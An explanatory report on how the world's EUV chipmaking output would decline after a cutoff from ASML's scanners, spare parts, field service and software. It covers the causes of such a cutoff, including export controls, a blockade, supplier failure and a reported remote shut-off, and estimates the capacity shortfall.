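# How chip output would decline if fabs lost ASML's EUV scanners, parts and servicing

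## What EUV scanners do and what keeps them running

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV scanners, the machines that do this printing. Chipmakers buy the scanners and run them in their own factories, or fabs. The main owners are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors in its EUV fabs, and the newer generations of memory that sit beside those processors also need EUV.

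A fab that owns a scanner still depends on ASML because parts wear out, mirrors lose reflectivity, and ASML's engineers do much of the upkeep. A "cutoff" here means the loss of access to any or all of new scanners, spare parts, replacement optics, field service and software support. A "fab loss" means the sudden end of a factory's output because somebody has destroyed it, seized it or shut it down. The claim at issue is that a fab loss ends output at once, while a cutoff leaves a working factory whose output then declines. A forecast that treats the two as one event because both reduce chip output would miss any such difference in timing. How fast output declines after a cutoff depends mostly on the scanner.

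### Printing a layer

Chipmakers build chips one layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film (the resist), projects a pattern onto the film from a master plate (the mask, or reticle), and washes away the parts that the light has loosened. It then etches or deposits material in the gaps. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

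The finest line a scanner can print follows a short formula, which van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, use to chart 35 years of progress:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower with better masks and resists. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older kind, use light of 193 or 248 nanometres. The best of them have an NA of 1.35, so their wavelength divided by NA is about 143 nanometres. For a standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, the figure is 41 nanometres. Multiplying that by a k₁ of roughly 0.32 gives features of 13 nanometres in a single exposure. ASML's newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print features of 8 nanometres.

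DUV scanners can print finer patterns than their optics allow in a single exposure if the fab splits one layer over several exposures, but this adds steps. At the 7-nanometre generation (a label that no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip), the DUV route takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7-nanometre processors for Huawei this way, so advanced chips are possible without EUV, but with longer production times and doubtful yields. DUV scanners also print most of the layers on chips that do use EUV, so the DUV scanners at a fab cut off from EUV supplies would already be busy.

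### Inside the scanner

An EUV scanner makes its light from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber at some 50,000 a second. A carbon-dioxide laser, which usually stands on the floor below the fab, hits each droplet twice. The first pulse spreads the droplet into a wider target, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers that light and sends it through a small opening into the rest of the machine. Because the collector is in the same chamber as the plasma, tin debris and fast ions gradually dull it.

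Very little of the laser's energy ends up as usable EUV light. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, a 2017 paper by Fomenkov, Brandt and other ASML engineers, reports that about 5% of the laser energy is converted to EUV light. After further losses in the chamber, the source needed more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 200 watts of EUV. Newer sources are much more powerful (ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts) but have the same layout.

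After the light passes through the opening, a set of mirrors called the illuminator shapes it and directs it at the mask, which is also a mirror. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the scanner can't use lenses and the whole light path has to be in vacuum. The projection mirrors then shrink the mask's pattern fourfold and cast it on the wafer, which moves on a fast stage in step with the mask. One scan covers a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, and the standard test wafer has 96 such fields.

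Each mirror reflects less than 70% of the light that reaches it. Fomenkov and colleagues give the example of ten reflections at 67% each, which leaves about 2% of the light. Because these losses compound, the machine is sensitive to small amounts of wear. If each of the ten mirrors lost one percentage point of reflectivity, the wafer would receive 14% less light.

A scanner has 100,000 components and weighs 180 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. ASML assembles the machine in Veldhoven from four main modules. For High-NA scanners, van Schoot and colleagues show that the wafer module comes from Veldhoven, the mask-handling module from ASML's site in Wilton, Connecticut, the light source from San Diego, where ASML's Cymer unit is based, and the optics from Zeiss SMT in Oberkochen, Germany. TRUMPF, another German company,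 builds the drive laser. High-NA and standard scanners share five of their eight main parts, including the light source and the wafer stage, so much of the supply chain serves both.

### Counting what a fleet can do

The natural unit for a scanner's work is the EUV pass: one exposure of one wafer for one layer. SemiWiki, writing up an ASML presentation from 2022, counted ten or more EUV layers on a 5-nanometre logic wafer, about 20 at 3 nanometres and about five on a wafer of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. (Tom's Hardware speaks of only "a handful" at 3 nanometres, but gives no count.) A layer with very fine features can need two passes. The yearly capacity of a fleet is then

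EUV passes per year = scanners × availability × hours in a year × throughput

Availability is the share of time a scanner is fit to run production wafers, and throughput is the number of wafers it exposes per hour while running. A cutoff would affect both, so estimates of lost chip output depend on accurate figures for each.

The number of scanners is the firmest figure here. An ASML document lists 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide, 26 decommissioned, and none in China. ASML drew it up after an April 2026 meeting with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who was worried that an EUV scanner had reached China. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported the figures in Hawkins and Leonard's *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*, published on June 19, 2026. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot took the same figures from Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm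 them.

ASML wrote the document to win an argument, but it had no obvious reason to misstate the total. Shipment figures are also consistent with it. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) counts 190 scanners shipped by the end of March 2023. ASML shipped another 48 in 2025 and 16 in the first quarter of 2026. To reach 340, including scanners since retired, it would have had to ship 86 in the seven quarters between, or about 49 a year, almost the same as in 2025. The installed base (the scanners working in customers' fabs) has grown since, as ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard scanners.

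It is less certain who owns them. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's installed EUV scanners at 56% in 2023, up from 50% in 2020. The figure has passed through several news outlets, and Liang and Ke point out in *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* that neither TSMC nor ASML has disclosed the real number. If the figure is right, TSMC's share would be about 176 of the 314. That share has probably fallen, because memory makers are buying heavily. South Korea accounted for 45% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, and SK hynix has ordered roughly 30 EUV scanners over two years. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) expects TSMC to get 38 of the 88 scanners that ASML delivers in 2027, or 43%.

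The best current availability figures are for High-NA scanners, the smallest part of the fleet. Their availability was 84% in July 2026, and ASML is aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer run, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. Only ten of these machines were running, at four customers. Intel, which already uses High-NA for some production layers, says availability meets its expectations. A comparable public figure for standard scanners is hard to find. A reasonable guess is 90% or slightly more, because ASML treats 90% as the level customers require for volume manufacturing, and standard scanners have been used for that for years. This guess applies to a fleet with ASML's full support. Even with that support, ASML is still working to improve availability for the installed machines, which its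 finance chief, Dassen, lists among the company's main research costs in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

Throughput varies a lot with the model. ASML rates the NXE:3400C, an older standard scanner, at 135 wafers an hour, the NXE:3600D at 160 and the current NXE:3800E at 220. ASML (2026) has since raised that last figure to 230. These ratings are for a clean collector and a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Real layers often need a higher dose, which slows the scan. In resist tests on small contact holes, van Schoot and colleagues report doses of 57.5 and 63 millijoules per square centimetre.

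### How far the formula overstates

For an NXE:3600D at 90% availability, the formula gives 1.26 million passes a year. Maas and colleagues provide figures from real fabs to compare with this estimate. By mid-2023, the best week for any single scanner averaged a little over 2,900 wafers a day, about three quarters of what the rated speed would give around the clock. Most scanners processed far fewer. In 2022, only 51 exposed more than half a million wafers, although ASML had shipped well over a hundred scanners by then.

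The fleet's cumulative exposures rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million a year later. The increase of 52 million works out to around 340,000 exposures for each of the about 150 scanners shipped by the middle of 2022, between a quarter and a third of what the formula gives for the models then in use.

Some of the gap comes from higher doses, and some from scanners that were still being set up or were used for research. Part of it must have been idle time, when working scanners were waiting for wafers. In a cutoff, a fab whose scanners stand idle part of the day can lose some of them before it loses any chips, but a fab that is slow because its layers need a high dose has no such spare capacity. Idle time has probably shrunk since 2022. Dassen attributes some of ASML's growth in service revenue in 2025 to certain customers using their lithography machines more heavily, and demand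 for AI chips has risen since. The formula gives maximum output, so estimating actual output also requires multiplying by the share of available time the fab uses.

### What a cutoff takes away

A fab loss sets every term in the formula to zero for that site. A cutoff leaves the building, the staff, the masks, the scanners and all the other equipment in place and removes inputs, which act on different terms:

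- New scanners add to the number of machines. Without them the fleet stops growing, but the existing machines carry on as before.
- Spare parts hold up availability. A scanner with a dead droplet generator or a faulty stage exposes nothing until somebody replaces the part.
- Replacement optics, the collector above all, hold up throughput, since a dimmer mirror means a longer exposure for the same dose.
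- Field service also holds up availability. ASML stations its own people near customers' fabs; ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles one, a second-line EUV support engineer in Chandler, Arizona.
- Software support covers remote diagnosis and many of the upgrades that raise throughput. ASML's scanners report back to the company continuously.

A government or a supplier can withhold some of these while still supplying others. Dutch rules already place a similar partial restriction on DUV scanners in China. ASML may service certain machines there but may not raise their throughput by more than 1%.

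It is hard to measure how much these inputs matter. ASML's sales of service and field upgrades were €8.2 billion in 2025, and ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows another €5.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier. But those figures include DUV scanners and combine repairs with optional improvements. ASML also told US officials that EUV scanners need constant upkeep from its employees. It had a motive to stress this, because it supports the claim that a scanner that ended up in China would be conspicuous and hard to run. It is also unclear from "constant" whether a scanner would stop after a week or a year without upkeep.

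Because the terms multiply, a 10% fall in each of the number of working scanners, their availability and their throughput would cut capacity by 27%. As a hypothetical example of a gradual decline, suppose that after a cutoff a fab's output falls in a straight line and reaches zero after two years. The fab would lose a quarter of its normal production in the first year, whereas the sudden loss of a fab would eliminate the whole year's production. But a cutoff can hit every EUV fab in the world on the same day. At that rate of decline, a worldwide cutoff would eliminate as many chips in its first year as the sudden loss of fabs with a quarter of the world's EUV output.

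Nobody has run a fleet of EUV scanners for long without ASML, so the gradual decline in output is an inference from how the scanners work. It assumes that no part needed by every scanner will run out within days, and that nobody will disable the scanners remotely. If either assumption is wrong, a cutoff would reduce output much as losing the fabs would.

Even then, a fab that had been cut off would still have its scanners, and the right parts and engineers could get many of them running again. A destroyed fab would need a new building and new machines. At Intel, assembling a single High-NA scanner on site took 250 engineers six months.

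## How a cutoff could happen and how complete it would be

The cause of a cutoff determines what support is lost and which fabs lose it, so any estimate of how fast output would fall has to start with the cause. An export ban can take away everything ASML provides, including an engineer's advice over the phone, while a fire at a supplier may affect a single part. A blockade of Taiwan would leave Intel's scanners in the United States with full support, but the loss of ASML's only optics maker would affect every owner of an EUV scanner.

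### Government controls

So far, governments have withheld EUV scanners only from China and a few other adversaries. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to a Chinese customer at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). China still has no known EUV scanner in production, and in June 2026 ASML denied shipping even a component designed specifically for one (Liu, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, 2026). Because China had never had an EUV scanner, the 2019 block doesn't show how a working fleet would decline.

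Chinese chipmakers bought DUV scanners instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are now running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+, and the current political fight is over maintaining them. The Netherlands introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines in 2023 and has tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). These controls include the 1% limit on throughput gains.

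These controls have sometimes turned out milder than first reported. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best DUV scanners in China when they expired at the end of that year. Whether or not those licences lapsed, servicing in China continued. Two years later, IO+ put the usual estimate of the service revenue ASML could still lose there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

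A bill now before the US Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would go much further. Representative Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. It would give allied countries that make key chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to match American controls on China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, based on the American content in their products. The bill covers foreign-made equipment with any controlled US-origin content, so ASML's scanners would be hard to exempt because their light sources come from San Diego.

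The bill defines servicing broadly, as in-person or remote work including installation, calibration, repair, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting and the sharing of good maintenance practice. American officials would have to refuse licences for all such servicing, and for new machines and components, at any Chinese facility on their list. A fab under these rules would lose everything ASML supplies. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

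A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is looser. Baumgartner prepared it for a committee meeting on 22 April, and the committee advanced the bill that day. The amendment gives allies 240 days and requires a licence for servicing, but does not plainly order officials to refuse one. Press reports in late November still gave 150 days, so it is unclear which wording Congress would pass.

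The difference affects how long chipmakers would have to stock up on spare parts. With the waivers each version allows, the deadline could fall anywhere from 150 to 300 days after the bill became law. The drafters evidently expect Chinese chipmakers to use that time, because under both versions officials must consider the risk of further stockpiling before granting an extension.

In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that Congress was negotiating to attach it to the annual defence bill, which greatly improved its chances (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reported on 7 December that Congress was due to vote later that month, while Republicans still held both houses. Sjoerdsma was about to fly to Washington to lobby against it, and the Dutch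 prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress. If the bill passes anyway, the Dutch government plans to ask the US administration not to enforce it.

After EU trade ministers met on 30 November, Sjoerdsma said that large member states and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). Šefčovič publicly defended Europe's existing export controls as effective, with "no leakage", Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported. The ministers also discussed what to do if the bill passed, but Sjoerdsma would not name any measures.

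None of this would affect a fab that runs EUV scanners today. Those fabs would be affected only if a government applied similar rules to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or another country with EUV scanners. The most likely way for that to happen is probably a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, after which the Dutch and American governments would presumably treat TSMC's fabs as Chinese ones.

A cutoff caused by a transatlantic trade war is less likely. IO+ reports that some Dutch critics call ASML Europe's strongest geopolitical lever, and Europe could in theory withhold ASML's parts and engineers from Intel and Micron. There is no sign that the EU plans to do this. The United States could respond by withholding the light sources made in San Diego, which ASML needs to finish any scanner.

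The MATCH Act has a long notice period, but another government might not allow one. Before the Dutch restrictions of 2024 took effect, US officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments already scheduled for China. In October 2022, American toolmakers pulled engineers out of some Chinese fabs within days of new US rules. A fab could have anywhere from almost no time to most of a year to prepare for a government cutoff.

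### War or blockade

A blockade of Taiwan would stop cargo and passengers, but the people and machines already on the island could stay. TSMC would get no new scanners and would have only the parts and replacement optics already in local warehouses. ASML's resident engineers could keep working unless the company evacuated them, but the specialists who fly in for difficult repairs could not come. ASML could diagnose faults remotely as long as the data links worked, but Taiwan depends on undersea cables that a hostile navy could cut.

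The Bangkok Post, carrying a Bloomberg story from May 2024, describes joint service contracts under which customers such as TSMC do some of the routine maintenance themselves. A blockaded fab might therefore be able to continue this simpler work for as long as it had parts.

Cutting off Taiwan would affect only part of the world's EUV fleet. TSMC probably owns about half of the installed base, and its fabs outside Taiwan would still have ASML's full support. ASML could also help fabs elsewhere by sending them the parts and scanners meant for Taiwan, but those fabs could not soon replace Taiwan's output, because TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips there. A war in Korea would cut off Samsung and SK hynix in much the same way, but the immediate shortage would be of memory chips.

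A tight blockade of Taiwan would probably halt TSMC's production for lack of power or materials long before its scanners' mirrors degraded, and the effect on the rest of the world would be similar to losing the fabs. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. Natural gas generates almost half of its electricity, and the island stores only a couple of weeks' supply. Fabs also depend on imported resist, which keeps for only months, and on a steady flow of gases and chemicals.

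The gradual decline would happen in a milder crisis. Chinese ships might impose a quarantine that lets fuel, food and chemicals through but turns back semiconductor equipment, or a war scare might lead ASML to withdraw its foreign staff and insurers to refuse to cover flights carrying its parts. Both scenarios are plausible, but they are a small share of what people usually mean by a war over Taiwan.

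Bloomberg's sources said the Dutch government has simulated an invasion of Taiwan to assess the risks, but they gave no results. If the fabs survived an invasion, TSMC would still face the disruption of the war, an export ban and possibly a deliberate shutdown of its scanners.

### A failure among ASML's suppliers

ASML itself could run short of a part if a supplier failed. Fabs would keep their engineers, their software and every part that did not depend on that supplier. The shortage would affect all scanner owners, but it would usually affect new scanners first, because ASML can't ship a machine with a part missing, while a working scanner needs a replacement only when that part fails.

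A slow failure of this kind was under way in the second half of 2026. In July China put Sindlhauser Materials, a German precision-manufacturing and coatings firm in ASML's supply chain, on its export-control list along with 13 other European companies. Sindlhauser needs Chinese rare earths, and by mid-October it was at risk of going out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

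EU and Chinese officials were then discussing a trade in which China would lift its restrictions on Sindlhauser and the EU would lift its restrictions on a Chinese firm accused of aiding Russia's war with Ukraine. The EU was expected to move first, which would require every member state's consent.

It is unclear which scanner parts use Sindlhauser's coatings, or how long ASML could manage without them. ASML would have the months between the listing and a possible closure to build up stock or look for another firm. But the same thing could happen to other suppliers. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to answer the MATCH Act with further limits on raw materials, so a law aimed at DUV scanners in China could reduce the supply of EUV parts outside China.

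In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory damaged part of the area that makes wafer clamps, which hold wafers flat inside EUV scanners. Later that month, ASML said it expected no significant effect on its scanner output for the year. This is good evidence that the company can absorb a small fire in one building, but weaker evidence about how it would cope with losing a whole site. ASML's assurance also concerned new machines rather than spare parts.

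ASML can protect the installed base from some shortages by building fewer new scanners and sending the parts to fabs instead. If a supplier lost half its output of a part and ASML stopped building new scanners, the remaining half would cover every repair, provided that repairs normally use no more of that part than new machines do. ASML planned to build around 65 standard scanners in 2026, for an installed base of 314 that spring. For a part with one unit per scanner, the remaining supply would therefore be enough if no more than about a fifth of working scanners needed a replacement each year. It would not be enough for parts that wear out faster than that, and stopping production of new scanners would not help if the supplier stopped completely.

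A complete stop at Zeiss would be the most serious threat to the supply of new machines. ASML has no second source of EUV optics, so it would stop building scanners once it had used up the sets it already held. Rebuilding the plant could take years. Scanners already in fabs would keep running on the mirrors they have, most of which wear much more slowly than the collector. Losing the San Diego plant would probably be worse for these scanners, because the parts that wear out fastest are in the light source.

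### Remote shut-off

After government controls, a blockade or a supplier failure, scanners would keep running until something wore out or broke, so chip output would fall gradually. The main exception is a remote shut-off, which would stop scanners that still worked.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when the officials asked about the threat. The sources linked this ability to the regular servicing and updates the scanners need, and said it would act as a kill switch.

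ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and several US government departments did not reply. The South China Morning Post's headline, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, attributes the ability to both companies. That article and the Bangkok Post's are versions of the same Bloomberg story, which relies on anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

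The story is still believable, because the scanners already exchange data with ASML and the company did not deny the claim when reporters asked. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that a military invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". His remark is consistent with a kill switch, but also with the factory simply losing its foreign suppliers.

How the shut-off works is not public, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If ASML has to send a command, TSMC or an occupying army could protect the scanners by disconnecting them from the network before the command arrives. If the scanners need regular permission from ASML to keep running, disconnecting them would stop them. In that case, any long break in software support would end production abruptly, even if nobody intended it. A cut undersea cable might cause such a break.

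It is also unknown whether ASML could reverse a shut-off or whether a shut-off would damage the machine. A software lock would let production resume once ASML lifted it, while damaged hardware would need parts and engineers. TSMC's joint service contract gives it access to its machines' systems, which might be enough to get round a lock. It is unclear who would order a shut-off, whether anyone has tested one on a working fleet, and whether ASML could also shut off scanners at Intel, Samsung or SK hynix.

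Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV scanners need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. But they gave no figure, and governments and companies hoping to deter an invasion had an interest in people believing that a captured scanner would soon be useless, so the claim deserves some skepticism.

Someone would have to shut the scanners off deliberately, unless they need regular permission to run. ASML would have no reason to disable a customer's machines because a supplier had failed, and little reason to disable those of a friendly fab under blockade. The MATCH Act would end servicing in China but does not order ASML to switch any machines off. The realistic trigger is an invasion in which TSMC's fabs were about to be captured.

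The table below shows how each route would affect a fab with EUV scanners. The entries for government controls are based on hypothetical rules as strict as the original MATCH Act, aimed at a country that has such fabs.

| Route | New scanners | Parts and optics | Field engineers | Software support | Where | How suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government controls | Lost | Lost, apart from stocks | Lost | Lost | The country under controls | Supplies stop within days or after months of notice; output then declines |
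| War or blockade | Lost | Lost, apart from local stocks | Visiting specialists lost; resident staff may stay | Kept while data links hold | Taiwan or South Korea | Supplies stop within days; power or materials may run out before scanners fail |
| Supplier failure | Reduced or lost | Only the affected parts | Kept | Kept | Worldwide | Weeks to months, as ASML's stocks run down |
| Remote shut-off | Probably lost | Probably lost | Probably lost | Probably the means of stopping the scanners | Reported for TSMC; unknown elsewhere | Output stops at once |

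## What stops first: new scanners and upgrades

After most kinds of cutoff, a fab would first lose the scanners it has on order. Its existing scanners would keep working as before, so at first output would fall short only of what the fab had planned. Planned growth is currently large because chipmakers are adding EUV scanners faster than in any earlier year.

### From order to first wafers

By July 2026, customers had ordered almost all the standard EUV scanners that ASML could build in 2027, and a large number for 2028 (ASML, 2026). JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief in September wrote that most new orders were for delivery in 2028, according to the Reuters story *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* (KSL). That implies a wait of 15 to 27 months for most new orders.

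With a queue that long, advance warning of a cutoff would do little to increase a fab's scanner count. Five months is enough time to build up a large stock of spare parts, but not to get extra scanners unless ASML hands over machines it was building for another customer.

ASML assembles each scanner in a clean-room bay in Veldhoven, takes it apart and flies it to the customer, which takes days. Rebuilding it there takes months. A High-NA machine at Intel took six months to rebuild, and a standard scanner should take less time because ASML's crews have installed hundreds of them.

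The fab then has to qualify the scanner before using it on wafers it means to sell. Engineers print test wafers, check that the lines are the right width and that each layer lines up with the one beneath (the overlay), and adjust the machine until its results match those of the fab's other scanners.

Qualification takes much longer for a new type of scanner. Intel finished assembling its first High-NA machine in April 2024. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Intel was using High-NA scanners in high-volume production, for some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. Intel has also qualified the layers it prints with High-NA on standard scanners, so it could keep printing them if High-NA deliveries stopped.

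Heise's *Lithography systems* puts the time from delivery of a scanner to chips in stores at more than a year for a new production line. An advanced wafer spends three or four months in the fab, and packaging, testing and distribution take perhaps two more. That leaves a rough estimate of six to nine months between delivery and the first production wafers. The time is probably shorter when a fab adds another scanner of a familiar model to a running line.

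At the 2026 rate of about 65 deliveries a year, some 30 to 50 scanners, around a tenth of the world's fleet, would be in customers' fabs on the day of a cutoff but would not yet have printed wafers for sale. If all of them went into service, EUV capacity would keep rising for most of a year after the last delivery, and the supply of finished chips would keep rising for a few months longer.

Whether half-built scanners would go into service depends on ASML's engineers, who install them. The MATCH Act counts installation as servicing, so rules copied from its original text would leave these scanners unfinished. If the cause was a failed supplier, the engineers would stay and could finish nearly every machine. In a blockade of Taiwan, completion would depend on how many engineers already lived on the island and whether all the crates had arrived.

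### The scanners that would not arrive

ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025, worth €11.6 billion, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a record of the company's results call by the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog. ASML has raised its production plans repeatedly since. In April 2026 it expected to build at least 60 standard scanners that year and at least 80 in 2027 (ASML 2026). By July it planned to build around 65 in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027, and was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. High-NA machines add only four or five to the 2026 total.

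JPMorgan analysts reported in September that ASML was studying ways to build more than 110 scanners in 2028. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

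The 2027 figure is fairly certain, because customers have ordered nearly all of it. The 2028 figure is less certain, because ASML told investors in July that it did not yet have orders for 110 scanners (Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). However, it does not need a new building to reach that number. It plans to move prototypes and research machines out of the assembly bays and to build each scanner more quickly. According to the JPMorgan note, the limit is assembly speed rather than the supply chain.

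Demand could also change. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion DUV scanners (its most advanced DUV type) than customers turned out to want in 2026. A slump in AI spending could just as easily lead ASML to overestimate demand.

A fab cut off from ASML would get neither additional scanners nor faster ones, so the number of undelivered machines understates the capacity it would miss out on. ASML told investors that delivering 30% more scanners in 2027 than in 2026 would add about 45% more new wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries. This is mainly because ASML is running out of the older NXE:3600D and will sell mostly the NXE:3800E, which is over 40% faster. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260 wafers an hour and help with capacity around 2028. ASML expects scanners with its 1,000-watt light source to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

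### Upgrades to scanners already in fabs

Fabs also gain capacity by upgrading the scanners they own. The NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 15.7 seconds. It spends part of that time exposing the wafer and the rest swapping wafers, measuring them and turning the stage round between fields. A more powerful light source delivers the same dose sooner, but this shortens only the exposure, so doubling the power does not double throughput. Better control of the stage and the sequence of steps shortens the time spent on the other steps.

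Raising a scanner's output from 220 to 230 wafers an hour saves only 0.7 seconds a wafer. But a 5% improvement across 314 scanners adds as much capacity as about 16 more scanners, a quarter of what ASML is building in 2026, without needing more floor space.

Upgrades are selling well partly because floor space has been scarce. ASML sold €2.8 billion of service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, €300 million more than it had expected, and it attributed the difference mainly to upgrades. It offers them for every version of its standard EUV scanner and plans new ones for 2027 and 2028, after customers asked it to hurry. ASML says many upgrades are largely software, so installing them takes little machine time and the fab gets the extra output almost immediately.

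A cutoff would stop further upgrades but would not undo those already installed. Software upgrades would end when software support ended. Installing a bigger laser or a new source module also requires parts and engineers, so losing software support, parts or engineers would prevent it.

If a government blocked only upgrades, as the Dutch limit on DUV throughput gains in China does, capacity would level off and stay there. If a fab had advance notice, installing every available software upgrade would probably be the quickest way to add capacity, since it is the only form of growth that doesn't have to wait for a place in ASML's assembly bays.

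### A frozen fleet

ASML listed 314 EUV scanners as in operation in spring 2026. If fabs added 80 in 2027, the lower of ASML's two figures for that year, and 110 in 2028, and retired none, the fleet would reach 504. Without new scanners, it would stay at 314, which is 190 (38%) fewer, even if every machine worked as well as it did when the cutoff began.

If fabs got no new scanners or upgrades but their existing scanners didn't wear out, output at the end of 2028 would still be 100% of today's level. That is about 38% less than planned, because output had been expected to reach 160% of today's level by then. Suddenly destroying 38% of the world's EUV capacity would be a different kind of loss, since it would immediately cut output to 62% of today's level.

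The example leaves out several things, and they don't all push in the same direction:

| Version of the example | Shortfall at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 314 scanners frozen, against 504 | 38% |
| Cutoff at the end of 2026 instead, with 85 deliveries planned for 2027: 363 scanners, against 558 | 35% |
| The first version, counted in wafers per hour instead of machines | 47% |
| The same, if upgrades would also have sped up the older scanners by 10% | 49% |
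| The first version, counting only scanners that have begun production | 26% to 30% |

The second row adds the roughly 49 scanners that ASML still had to ship in 2026 after the first quarter. The rows based on speed assume that the existing fleet averages 160 wafers an hour and that new machines run at 230. The 160 figure is a guess, since the fleet mixes machines rated at 135 with others rated at 230, but any plausible average gives a bigger shortfall than a plain count of machines. The 10% for upgrades is only an illustration.

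The last row applies the lag of six to nine months between delivery and production. Many of the scanners due in 2028 would not print chips for sale until 2029, so the output lost by the end of 2028 would be smaller than an estimate based on deliveries alone. The rest of the loss would come during 2029.

Retirements would make only a small difference, because owners have retired few EUV scanners so far and would have a strong incentive to keep old ones running while chips are scarce.

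Where the cutoff applies could matter far more. The example assumes a worldwide cutoff. If only Taiwan were cut off, fabs elsewhere could take the scanners meant for it, and the world's fleet might grow almost as planned, with delays where those fabs had no space ready.

Having 38% fewer scanners does not necessarily mean 38% fewer AI chips or a 38% smaller compute stock (the total computing power of AI chips in existence). The number of AI chips also depends on how many scanners each gigawatt of them needs.

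### New fabs and new process generations

The missing deliveries would barely affect existing production lines. Fouquet told investors in July that new scanners are going to 2-nanometre production and will later go to 1.4-nanometre production, while many of the upgrades are for earlier generations. The latest AI accelerators are made on 3-nanometre lines, and many of the other chips in AI systems are made on 5- and 4-nanometre lines, all of which already have their scanners. The chips most at risk are therefore the successors to those on sale today. Production at 2 nanometres would stop expanding, and 1.4-nanometre chips might never reach high volume.

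After a cutoff in early 2027, contractors would go on finishing clean rooms for which no scanners were coming, because fabs take years to build. Clean-room space was tight in 2026, and an analyst at Berenberg suggested on the July call that much more would open in 2027 and 2028. Memory makers are building several very large fabs that will start up in phases over the coming years. The owners of new fabs could still buy etching and deposition machines from other companies, but a line that can't print its finest layers can't make the chips it was designed for.

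An owner could move scanners in from an older fab, but it would have to take them apart, rebuild them and qualify them again. This takes each machine out of production for months and normally requires ASML's engineers. Converting an older line to a newer generation in place avoids the move, but a 3-nanometre wafer needs up to twice as many EUV layers as a 5-nanometre one, so the same scanners could process perhaps half as many wafers. The oldest machines might also fail to meet the new generation's tighter overlay requirements. Either way, the owner makes newer chips by making fewer older ones, and the total number of EUV passes stays the same at best.

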